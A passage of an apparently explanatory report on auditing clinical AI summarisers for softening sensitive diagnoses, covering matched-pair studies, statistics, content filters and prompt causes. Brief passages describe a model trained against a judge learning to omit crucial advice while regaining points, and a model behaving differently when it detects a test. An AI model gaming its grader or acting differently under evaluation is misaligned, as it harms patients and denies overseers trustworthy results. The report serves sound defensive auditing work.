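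Length and position can mislead in the same way. "Alcohol use disorder, severe, drinking up to the day of admission" has more words to lose than "severe asthma". These differences can also hide selective softening, for instance if the hospital's notes always list suicide attempts at the top. A regression can adjust for length, position and number of mentions, but not for features that nobody recorded. Matched pairs avoid much of this problem by keeping the rest of the record the same.

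### What happened when one study swapped gender

The most relevant test of this kind changed the patient's gender instead of a diagnosis. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) started with descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers for a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used Llama 3 to correct the spelling and punctuation, then to produce a version of each text with the gender swapped. Rickman kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, apart from gendered words. This left 617 records of up to 500 words each.

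Four models summarised both versions: Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019. Each model summarised each version at six maximum lengths, giving 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's announcement, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.

Rickman planned to use three sentiment classifiers to compare the tone of the summaries, and first ran them on the source texts, where the two versions differed only in gender. One classifier, based on DistilBERT, scored the versions differently. An appendix to the working-paper version reports an effect size of 0.33 to 0.39 for this classifier and less than 0.02 for the other two. Rickman rejected it because its own bias would have looked like bias in the summaries. An auditor who uses an LLM judge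 can take the same precaution by giving it faithful summaries of both versions and checking that it flags them equally often.

Scores from the two remaining classifiers, Regard and SiEBERT, had a correlation of only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Regard rated longer summaries as more positive, while SiEBERT rated them as more negative. They also gave opposite directions for BART's gender difference. Tone scores like these are weak evidence unless other evidence supports them.

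Rickman compared the scores with a mixed-effects regression, which predicts each summary's score from the model, the gender, the combination of the two and the maximum length. The regression gives every record its own baseline because the 48 summaries of one person's needs resemble each other, and an ordinary regression would treat them as 48 independent pieces of evidence. Gemma's summaries scored as more positive for women than for men on both classifiers, but the differences were small, at 0.007 for Regard and 0.042 for SiEBERT on scales from 0 to 1. Llama 3's scores did not differ significantly by gender on either classifier.

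The words themselves are more revealing. Rickman counted terms related to health in all the summaries by each model:

| Terms | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women, although the records differed only in gender. It also used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. "Despite", as in managing well despite an impairment, was more common for women. No single word differed significantly by gender in Llama 3's summaries.

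Some of the paired examples would count as softening by the definition used here. Gemma's summary for a man included "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but its summary for a woman with the same record used the phrase "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the summaries described the man as receiving care under the Mental Health Act and the woman as having her care needs managed by a specialist nurse.

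Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for men instead of leaving them out for women. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 hallucinated ones, so omission is the better explanation.

The evidence that Gemma played down women's needs is fairly strong. Individual words had to pass two tests, including a regression that allowed for differences between records, and about 400 synthetic notes showed a similar pattern. The totals in the table are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the test treated every word as independent even though each model summarised each record 12 times. Llama 3 also prepared the source texts, which could conceivably have helped it, but the sentence-by-sentence check suggests this is unlikely to explain its even results.

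For a hospital, the study has a more serious gap. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence because swapping the patient's gender would not produce a comparable situation. That is reasonable in a test of gender, but it removed one of the sensitive findings that most need checking. The study also shows selectivity by patient, not by diagnosis, so its comparison would not detect a model that softened alcohol use disorder equally in men and women.

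### Evidence from newer models

The models Rickman tested date from 2024 or earlier and were small even then. The two newer ones have seven or eight billion parameters. A few searches found no repeat of the test on newer models. LSE reports that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but that nobody has established which models they use.

The nearest later work on summaries, *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025), measured how well three models, including GPT-4.1 Nano, kept details about participants' ages when summarising biomedical studies. Accuracy varied by age group and was lowest for studies of adults. But the researchers did not swap ages within otherwise identical texts, so differences between the studies could account for some of the variation.

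Newer matched-pair studies have examined clinical decisions instead of summaries, and their results conflict. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain who differed only in race and sex. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Responses varied much more between models than between patients. The same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

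*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) found large differences in how models triaged men and women with the same headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 96.7% of younger men to the emergency room but only 6.7% of women of the same age. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini differed in the same direction, and the difference disappeared in all three models at age 65. The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a condition linked to women of childbearing age, and sent them to an outpatient appointment instead.

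These findings can both be true. Wong used a single set of symptoms for which gender changes the likely diagnosis, and other cases may not show differences this large. Young and Matthews used 56 cases in which gender mattered less to the answer. Together, the findings suggest that the same detail can strongly affect newer models' answers in some situations and have no effect in others, so a hospital needs results for its own model and for the diagnoses it cares about.

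There is also some indirect evidence about diagnoses. Young and Matthews cite an emergency triage audit in which a history of psychiatric illness or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance status did not. The audit covered triage decisions, and a model can misjudge a patient's priority while summarising the record accurately. Still, the finding is a good reason to test diagnoses directly instead of relying on a reassuring result for race or gender.

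### Swapping a diagnosis

Published tests that swap sensitive findings mostly compare a finding's presence with its absence. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) compares a case in which the patient denies any tobacco, alcohol or substance use with a version in which the patient smokes daily and sometimes takes recreational drugs. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase, such as a need for an interpreter, to an otherwise unchanged case.

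Neither approach works well for softening. If one version contains no addiction, there is no diagnosis in it to soften. Adding a phrase also makes the record longer and gives the model one more item to fit in. A test of softening has to replace a sensitive diagnosis with a control of equal urgency:

1. Take a record that contains severe asthma and write a second version with severe alcohol use disorder in the same places, with the same number of mentions and the same qualifiers.
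2. Change the drugs and test results that depend on the diagnosis, so that neither version contradicts itself.
3. Ask two clinicians to confirm that the next doctor would need each diagnosis about equally.
4. Summarise both versions several times with the hospital's own model, prompt and settings.
5. Grade the summaries, and compare each alcohol version with its own asthma version.

No swap of this kind is perfect. If the auditor changes only the name of the diagnosis, the alcohol version will still list asthma inhalers and breathing tests, and a model might reasonably treat the diagnosis as doubtful. If she also changes everything that depends on it, the versions differ in more than the diagnosis. Doctors also tend to put alcohol under social history and asthma under medical history. Keeping these headings puts the finding in a different place in each version, but putting both under one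 heading makes one record look odd.

Gender swaps have similar problems. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency triage, excluded conditions such as pregnancy and prostate complaints from its swaps. It also changed the patient's gender and name separately to distinguish their effects. One swap replaced the name with another from the same gender and racial group, which should make no difference.

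An auditor can apply this idea by swapping one control for another, such as severe asthma for severe chronic obstructive lung disease. If the model softens those two at very different rates, it is sensitive to the choice of diagnosis in general, and a gap between alcohol and asthma would be weaker evidence of systematic softening. Using several controls for each sensitive diagnosis also helps, because a single control may have peculiarities of its own. Young and Matthews used at least two names for each group for the same reason.

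Some swaps need very few changes. A record could describe a paracetamol overdose as intentional in one version and accidental in the other, with the same blood tests and treatment. The next doctor needs to know about a suicide attempt more than about an accident, so a good summariser should keep "intentional" more reliably than "accidental". This makes selective softening harder to detect, but if the model drops "intentional" more often, unequal importance can't be the explanation.

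Grading can also introduce bias, because the grader can see which summary mentions alcohol and may check it more closely. Software could replace both diagnoses with "condition X" before grading. The grader then couldn't identify the diagnosis from "condition X, severe", but "drinks socially" would still reveal that the summary involves alcohol. For phrases like that, the best safeguard is probably a second grader who doesn't know the purpose of the audit.

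### Running each record more than once

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that a matched pair can show that the changed detail caused a difference, but not why. To show causation, the difference must recur across more than one pair of outputs, because a language model can give two different answers to the same input.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases through a clinical system ten times each, without changing anything, and compared six decisions between runs. For their main model, two runs disagreed on a decision 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had given the model no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The study compared decisions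 rather than summaries, which can vary in many more ways.

A hospital might therefore compare how often the two versions of a record get different treatment with how often repeated runs of one version do. This is a reasonable starting point, but it can miss a large effect. For an outcome with two possibilities, such as softened or not softened, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

expected disagreement between versions = average disagreement between repeated runs + (difference in rates)²

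Say the model softens alcohol use disorder in 40% of runs and asthma in 20%. Two runs of the alcohol version disagree 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, and two runs of the asthma version disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, which averages 40%. One run of each version disagrees 40% + (0.4 − 0.2)² = 44% of the time. The model softens alcohol use disorder twice as often as asthma, but runs of different versions disagree only 4 percentage points more often than runs of the same version.

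The direction of the disagreements reveals systematic softening that their number alone does not. In 100 pairs of records with one summary of each version, the auditor would expect 32 pairs in which the model softens only the alcohol diagnosis and 12 in which it softens only the asthma. The other 56 pairs agree, so they give no information about direction. McNemar's test, which compares the 32 with the 12, gives p ≈ 0.004. The test needs only one run of each version if there are enough different records.

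Repeated runs help measure the size of the effect in a given record. If the model softens the alcohol diagnosis in four of five runs and the asthma in one of five, the difference for that record is 60 percentage points, and the auditor can average these differences over all records. She shouldn't reduce the five runs to a majority verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that majority voting over five runs removed 39% of the disagreement, but doctors receive a single draft, not the majority of five.

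Turning down the model's randomness setting (temperature) creates the same problem. At a temperature of zero, repeated runs no longer disagreed for three of four models on the researchers' computer, but runs of one model on an outside company's servers still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons. A test at zero may be easier to interpret, but it could miss softening that occurs in one in five drafts if the hospital's tool runs at a higher temperature. The audit should use the settings that produce doctors' drafts.

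### Several findings from one patient

The coin-toss calculation treats the 40 changes as independent, but findings in one patient's summary may change in the same direction. In the extreme case, ten patients contribute four changes each, and all four go the same way. The audit then has only ten independent observations, and a split of roughly 31 to 9 becomes 8 to 2. The p-value rises from 0.0007 to about 0.11.

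Real audits fall between these extremes. One simple remedy is to count each patient once, according to whether more of their findings went up or down. Another is to resample whole patients at random many times and see how much the result varies. A mixed-effects regression like Rickman's uses all the findings and gives each record its own baseline, which makes it the most efficient choice if the hospital has a statistician.

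Repeated runs need the same treatment. Twenty summaries of one record give a precise estimate of how the model handles that record, but little information about how it handles others. Young and Matthews illustrate this limit with the smaller of their two case sets, which had six cases. Their test calculates how often a result at least as extreme would arise if the sign of each case's difference were random. Six cases allow only 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs, and the two most extreme are all positive and all negative. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/64, about 0.03, even with a thousand runs per case. They relied mainly on the other set, which had 50 cases.

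For a fixed budget, testing more records is usually more useful than running the same records more times. Bellibatlu and colleagues first tried four cases and got an overall disagreement rate of 13.6% instead of 8.7%, with the decisions in a different order. They describe that attempt as misleading. A hospital that tests three matched pairs 50 times each could make the same mistake while believing it had tested 150 pairs.

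### Testing many categories at once

An audit that compares six categories of sensitive finding with controls on four properties (severity, certainty, timing and attribution) makes 24 comparisons. If the model treats sensitive findings and controls alike and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. A hospital that reports only its most striking result would then usually be reporting a "significant" difference that arose by chance.

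The best protection is to choose one main comparison before seeing the summaries, such as the rate at which the model softens or omits all sensitive findings against the same rate for all controls. The 24 detailed comparisons then show where a difference comes from, and the auditor corrects them for their number. Two corrections are common:

- **Holm's method** limits the chance of any false positive. The smallest of 24 p-values has to be below 0.05/24, or 0.0021, the next below 0.05/23, and so on, stopping at the first failure.
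- **The Benjamini–Hochberg method** limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It ranks the p-values and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/24, then accepts that one and all the smaller ones.

Holm's method suits a hospital that would withdraw a tool because of one category, since a single false positive could make it withdraw the tool by mistake. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for categories to examine further. Rickman used it for thousands of individual words and acknowledges that the correction can discard real differences. BART, for example, used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. The difference is not significant, but one false suggestion that a woman makes unwise decisions could affect her care.

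A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the model treats the two groups equally. To test for equality, Young and Matthews set a margin and checked whether the confidence interval for each difference lay entirely inside it. All their differences in pain ratings fell within one point on a ten-point scale, which is evidence of near-equality. For decisions about opioids, their first study couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, so they report only that they detected no difference. A hospital could decide in advance to tolerate a gap of up to three percentage points between sensitive and control findings, and call the model even-handed only if the whole confidence interval is within that margin.

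Combining categories can hide systematic changes. If a model softens alcohol use disorder and hardens psychosis, the two effects can cancel out and leave an even overall split between softening and hardening. The auditor should therefore check each category even when the main comparison shows no imbalance, and retest any surprising result on new records before acting on it.

### Which pattern the results support

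The table assumes that the auditor has corrected for unequal detection rates and allowed for several findings from the same patient.

| Observation | Random error | General softening | Selective softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes split about evenly in both groups, with similar rates of change and omission | Supports | Counts against a strong lean | Counts against a large difference |
| 31 of 40 sensitive changes are softened, with no controls checked | Unlikely, if findings had equal room to rise and fall | Possible | Possible, but untested |
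| 31 of 40 sensitive changes and 30 of 40 control changes are softened, with similar rates per finding | Unlikely, on the same condition | Supports | No evidence |
| 31 of 40 sensitive changes and 24 of 40 control changes are softened, with equal numbers of findings checked | Unlikely as a full explanation | Supports, since 55 of all 80 are softened | Not established |
| The model softens well-matched sensitive findings clearly more often per finding than controls | Unlikely | Possible as well | Supports |
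| The model omits sensitive findings clearly more often than well-matched controls | Unlikely | No direct evidence | Supports, through omission |
| One of 24 comparisons gives p = 0.03 | Fully compatible | No evidence | Needs a repeat on new records |
| In matched pairs, the two versions differ about as often as repeated runs do | Compatible | Not tested | Not ruled out: check the direction |
| In matched pairs from many records, the model softens the sensitive version more often, and swaps between controls show no such gap | Very unlikely | Possible as well | Strongest support |

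## Finding the cause and correcting it

After an audit confirms that a tool selectively softens sensitive findings, the hospital has to find which part of the system is responsible. Software selects the notes and may shorten them, a prompt tells the model how to write, and a content filter can block text entering or leaving the model. More software or a clinician may then edit the draft. If a note about a suicide attempt never reaches the model, replacing the model won't help.

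### Following a finding through the system

The easiest test doesn't require generating new summaries. For each altered finding, the auditor compares the source record with the notes the software sent to the model, the model's raw output, the draft the clinician saw and the signed version. The change happened at the step that produced the first text in which the finding is weaker or missing. This works only if the hospital or its vendor keeps all four texts.

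Sometimes the model never receives the relevant notes. After their first round of testing, Carenzo and colleagues stopped sending GPT-4 some nursing notes, board-round notes and other entries because the doctors considered them less informative for a discharge summary. That is a sensible way to reduce clutter, but a nurse may be the one who recorded how much a patient drinks. A lawful withholding rule can also keep notes from the model. To test whether missing notes caused the change, the auditor adds them in an isolated system and reruns the summary.

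Length limits can also cause findings to be lost. When a record in the London system exceeded GPT-4's limit of 128,000 tokens, the software divided it into five overlapping pieces and had the model delete repeated information from each before summarising. A model doing this might treat "alcohol use disorder, severe" as a repeat of "alcohol use disorder" and delete the more specific version. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) describes three tools that each seemed to have a few isolated faults, until pooled results showed that quality fell in all three once the input passed a certain length. Raising the limit, or shortening the record without changing the finding, tests whether length is the cause.

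Comparing the model's raw output with the signed summary reveals later edits. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* is also about such edits. If "severe" is in the raw output but not in the signed summary, software or a clinician removed it. A clinician may have had a good reason, such as a new assessment.

### Content filters

Carenzo and colleagues ran GPT-4 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which uses separate classification models to check the prompt and the output. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists four categories of harmful content (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). By default, the filter blocks medium and high severity in every category, according to *Configure content filters*. Customers can adjust the threshold, but they need approval to turn the filter off or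 to make it label text without blocking it.

Microsoft classes medical references to self-harm as safe, but it classes wishes about suicide and personal experiences of it as medium severity. A psychiatrist's note that quotes a patient's wish to die fits both descriptions. Alcohol use disorder and HIV aren't in any of the filter's four categories, so a filter is unlikely to explain why a summary changed alcohol use disorder to "drinks socially". A filter is a more plausible cause if the missing findings mostly concern suicidality, abuse or violence.

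Developers have complained about such blocks on Microsoft's forum. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, reported that the filter blocked phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied" in psychologists' notes. Elhanafy (2025), in *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case*, described runs that ended as "incomplete" when a patient mentioned self-harm or violence. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, received a refusal message for medical booking requests, but that message could have come from the model instead of the filter. These individual reports are unverified and can't show how common the problem is.

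In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, the filter prevented a usable response for 3 of 200 emergency department notes. In *MedAlign* (2023), for 44 of 303 questions about patient records, it stopped at least one version of GPT-4 from answering. One phrase that triggered the filter described a baby's difficulty with breastfeeding. Filters may have improved since then.

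A block is normally easy to notice. A blocked prompt returns an error, and blocked output is marked "content_filter" and occasionally includes part of the text. The loss is silent only if the software ignores the error or marker and continues with whatever text remains.

*MedAlign* illustrates how this could happen. One version of its system sent GPT-4 a single request of up to 32,000 tokens, too short to hold most of the records in full, while another sent each record in pieces. Excluding the 44 questions raised accuracy by 9.8 percentage points for the first version but only 3.3 for the second. The researchers suggest that when the filter blocked one piece, the second version could keep its answer from the others. That helped in the test, but a discharge summary written this way could omit a suicide attempt without any sign of a problem.

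The auditor should search the logs for errors and "content_filter" markers, then rerun the affected records with the filter set to label content without blocking it. If the hospital can't get approval for that setting, it can repeatedly split a blocked record in half until it finds the passage responsible. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) used this method on encyclopedia text that two other providers had refused. One filter gave inconsistent results, so the researchers accepted a single block as final but required three passes in a row.

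Workarounds can cause the same problem as the filter. A Microsoft moderator advised Müller to send the model only "redacted or clinician-approved sections". If the redaction removes any mention of suicidal thoughts, the summary will omit them too.

### Instructions, training and design

If a finding reaches the model intact but is weaker in the summary, the prompt is the easiest cause to test. A request for brevity or for empathy, like the one in the German psychiatric study, could soften a diagnosis. When Asgari and colleagues revised one prompt over four versions, major omissions across 25 notes fell from 61 to none.

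They aimed to change only one thing per experiment and to use the same consultations each time, but some of their comparisons changed several things. For example, one revised prompt more than halved major omissions. It asked for more precise terms, important negative findings and the status of each problem, but it also used different headings and dropped the one for "sensitive information". The result shows that the new prompt was better overall, but not which change helped.

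A tendency acquired in training is harder to isolate, because a hospital can't retrain a vendor's model. The best available test is to give the model a short, complete record and a plain prompt, with no filter. If it still selectively softens sensitive findings and another model under the same conditions doesn't, the first model's training is the likely cause. The test can't show which part of the training was responsible.

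LLM judges are one possible cause of softened summaries. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that developers who use a judge's scores to train a model or choose a prompt may favour errors that the judge overlooks. Since judges often miss omissions, a model could learn to omit more. They cite a study in which a model trained on a points system delayed crucial advice, such as calling emergency services, and regained the points by adding extra recommendations. By physicians' criteria, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. The study is evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show that any hospital's summaries have been softened this way. A hospital that tries ten prompts and keeps the one its judge scores highest runs the same risk.

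The softening could also be deliberate. A vendor might tell its tool to leave out sensitive details because patients will read the text. To check, the hospital should ask the vendor for the full prompt, its revision history, the product specification and the source of the training labels.

### A worked investigation

In this invented example, an auditor reruns the same records, which contain 400 sensitive findings and 400 matched controls. She restores the original set-up before each new change. Unless labelled otherwise in the table, each percentage is the share of findings softened or omitted in the drafts. The example assumes that reviewers catch every softened or omitted finding.

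| Set-up | Sensitive | Control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 6% | Selective softening, cause unknown |
| Original, run again | 17% | 6% | A change of one point could be chance |
| Restricted notes included | 18% | 6% | No sign that missing notes cause the gap |
| Higher input limit | 17% | 5% | No sign that the length limit causes it |
| "Be concise" removed | 14% | 2% | The instruction softens or removes findings of both kinds |
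| "Use tactful language" removed | 9% | 6% | The instruction causes most of the gap |
| Filter labels without blocking | 15% | 6% | The filter may contribute: check the logs |
| Different model | 17% | 6% | The gap is not peculiar to the first model |
| Signed versions graded instead of drafts | 15% | 5% | The softening precedes editing, and doctors correct some of it |
| Tactful instruction removed and filter changed | 7% | 6% | Together, the two changes remove most of the gap |

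Removing "Be concise" lowers both rates by four points, so the gap stays at 12 points. The ratio rises from three to seven, so an auditor who looked only at the ratio might think the change had made the tool more selective.

The filter result depends on only 12 findings, some of which could have changed by chance. If all 12 concern suicide or violence and the logs show a block for each, the filter is almost certainly the cause. In the last row, with 400 findings in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference runs from about −2 to 4 percentage points, so a hospital that tolerates a gap of up to 3 points couldn't yet conclude that the tool is within that limit.

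Changing one component at a time can miss overlapping causes. If a restriction and a length limit each remove the same psychiatric note, lifting only one will not restore it. The auditor should therefore test likely combinations before ruling a component out.

### A pattern in the output doesn't reveal a motive

The example shows that the instruction to be tactful causes most of the gap, but it doesn't show why someone wrote it. A developer might have wanted kinder wording for patients, or copied the line from another product without thinking about diagnoses, and the summaries would be the same either way. Evidence of intention has to come from design documents, messages and the people involved.

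If a model learned in training to soften addiction diagnoses, counting the softened diagnoses also can't show why. Its developers may have rewarded polite language, or its training texts may have used euphemisms. Asking the model why it wrote "drinks socially" doesn't help much, because it generates a new answer that may not describe what caused the earlier wording.

An audit should also include a random sample of the summaries the tool wrote for real patients. Planted alterations and matched pairs both use specially prepared texts. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and tidy notes about an invented patient could make the test detectable. If the tool softens more findings in the real summaries than in tests, the auditor should first check whether longer or messier records explain the difference.

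### Warning users and correcting records

The hospital should warn clinicians as soon as it has confirmed the pattern, without waiting for the cause. The warning should name the affected diagnoses, describe how the tool changes them and give the dates, so that a doctor knows when to open the original notes. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes would be much less useful. If clinicians can't realistically check every affected draft, the hospital should switch the tool off for patients with those diagnoses.

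Affected records are easier to find if the hospital labelled them as AI-generated. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026), a review of 74 official documents, found that guidance in Manitoba calls for AI-generated notes to name the system that wrote them. Ontario's privacy commissioner requires systems to flag unreviewed text and prevent its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. A hospital should also store the model and prompt versions with each summary, because the problem may affect only some versions.

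As in the audit, the search should start from source records that contain sensitive findings, and clinicians need to compare each record with its summary. Checking 1,000 summaries at 11 minutes each would take about 180 hours. Patients whose current prescriptions or next admission could depend on the finding should come first.

A correction should carry a date and leave the original wording visible, subject to local rules on amending records. The hospital also has to send the correction to everyone who received the summary, such as a family doctor or nursing home, and check whether later summaries copied the softened phrase.

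To prevent new cases, the software can copy sensitive diagnoses into the summary word for word from the structured problem list, which stores diagnoses in separate fields. The model then can't change "alcohol use disorder, severe" in the copied text. If the narrative below still includes "drinks socially", the reader can at least see the contradiction. But the list may be incomplete or out of date. *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* notes that routine data often record self-harm imprecisely and in free text, so a past suicide attempt might not be on the list. Rules on withholding diagnoses would still apply to the copied diagnoses.

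Changing the prompt or model may address the cause directly, but a sensible change can make other errors worse. When Asgari and colleagues added a step that extracted facts before writing the note, major omissions rose from 24 with their structured prompt to 47, and major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, according to an LLM judge. The same prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

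They recommend comparing the old version directly with the new one on cases that weren't used to develop it. The assessors shouldn't know which version wrote which text, and the hospital should decide in advance what result would make it reverse the change. To check for softening, the auditor should repeat the same audit with the same findings, grading scale and detection tests. The auditor should also count hardening and hallucinations, because a prompt that requires the model to state severity may lead it to invent it.

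### Repeating the audit after updates

A successful correction may not last. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of cases whenever the model, the prompt or the method of selecting documents changes. Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend rerunning them when the record templates the system reads change. *AI Assurance* (2026) advises hospitals that change the model and prompt together to test each change separately first.

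Hospitals may not know that a model has been updated, because *AI Assurance* reports that providers sometimes change hosted models without announcing it. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from one model passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. The researchers suspected an unannounced infrastructure change, although ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure. A report on AI scribes by the South West Healthcare Centre of Digital Excellence, cited by Atiku, provides stronger evidence. It found that suppliers' accuracy was "not consistent over time" because they regularly updated their algorithms. Hospitals should therefore repeat the audit at fixed intervals as well as after announced updates.

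Testing on fixed cases can reveal the return of a known fault but not how the tool handles this month's patients, so clinicians also need to review new summaries. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before seeing the AI draft, partly to notice the gradual loss of psychosocial details. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose tracking how often clinicians disagree with the judge on cumulative-sum charts, which add up small departures from an expected rate so that a slow change becomes visible.

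The judge can change as well. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, in Fox and colleagues' check of three commercial scribes, a new instruction to the judge raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a hospital replaces its judge and its summariser in the same month, it can't tell which one changed the softening rate. It could separate the two effects by running the new judge on old summaries that clinicians have already graded.

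Vendors also monitor their own products. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a 2026 account by the company Abridge of how it continually uses LLM judges to monitor the quality of its notes, but caution that the company is describing its own practice. A hospital could ask its vendor for monitoring results broken down by type of diagnosis.

User feedback is too sparse to replace any of this. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model built into an academic medical centre's record system, where users rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Resident doctors used the system often but rarely gave feedback, while nurses gave it more readily. If the model softened a finding in summaries read mostly by residents, the error could go unreported for months.

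### The privacy cost of the audit

An audit of sensitive findings requires reviewers to read about patients' suicide attempts, addictions and HIV status, which they would otherwise have no reason to see. Removing names helps, but a detailed psychiatric history can still identify someone. Reviewers need the sensitive passages, so the hospital can't remove those. It can limit the number of reviewers, log what they open and set a date for deleting the working copies.

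Rerunning the same records for each test, as in the worked example, avoids exposing more patients' records. A judge from a second company may catch errors that the first misses, but using one means sending the records to another organisation unless the hospital can run the judge itself. *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* tested language models inside an NHS trust's own systems. One model searched the notes of 1,000 psychiatric patients for possible self-harm, and experts then read 1,352 of the notes it flagged. A local model can reduce the number of records people have to open, but any finding it misses is also left out of the audit, so reviewers still need to read a small random sample of the notes it didn't flag.
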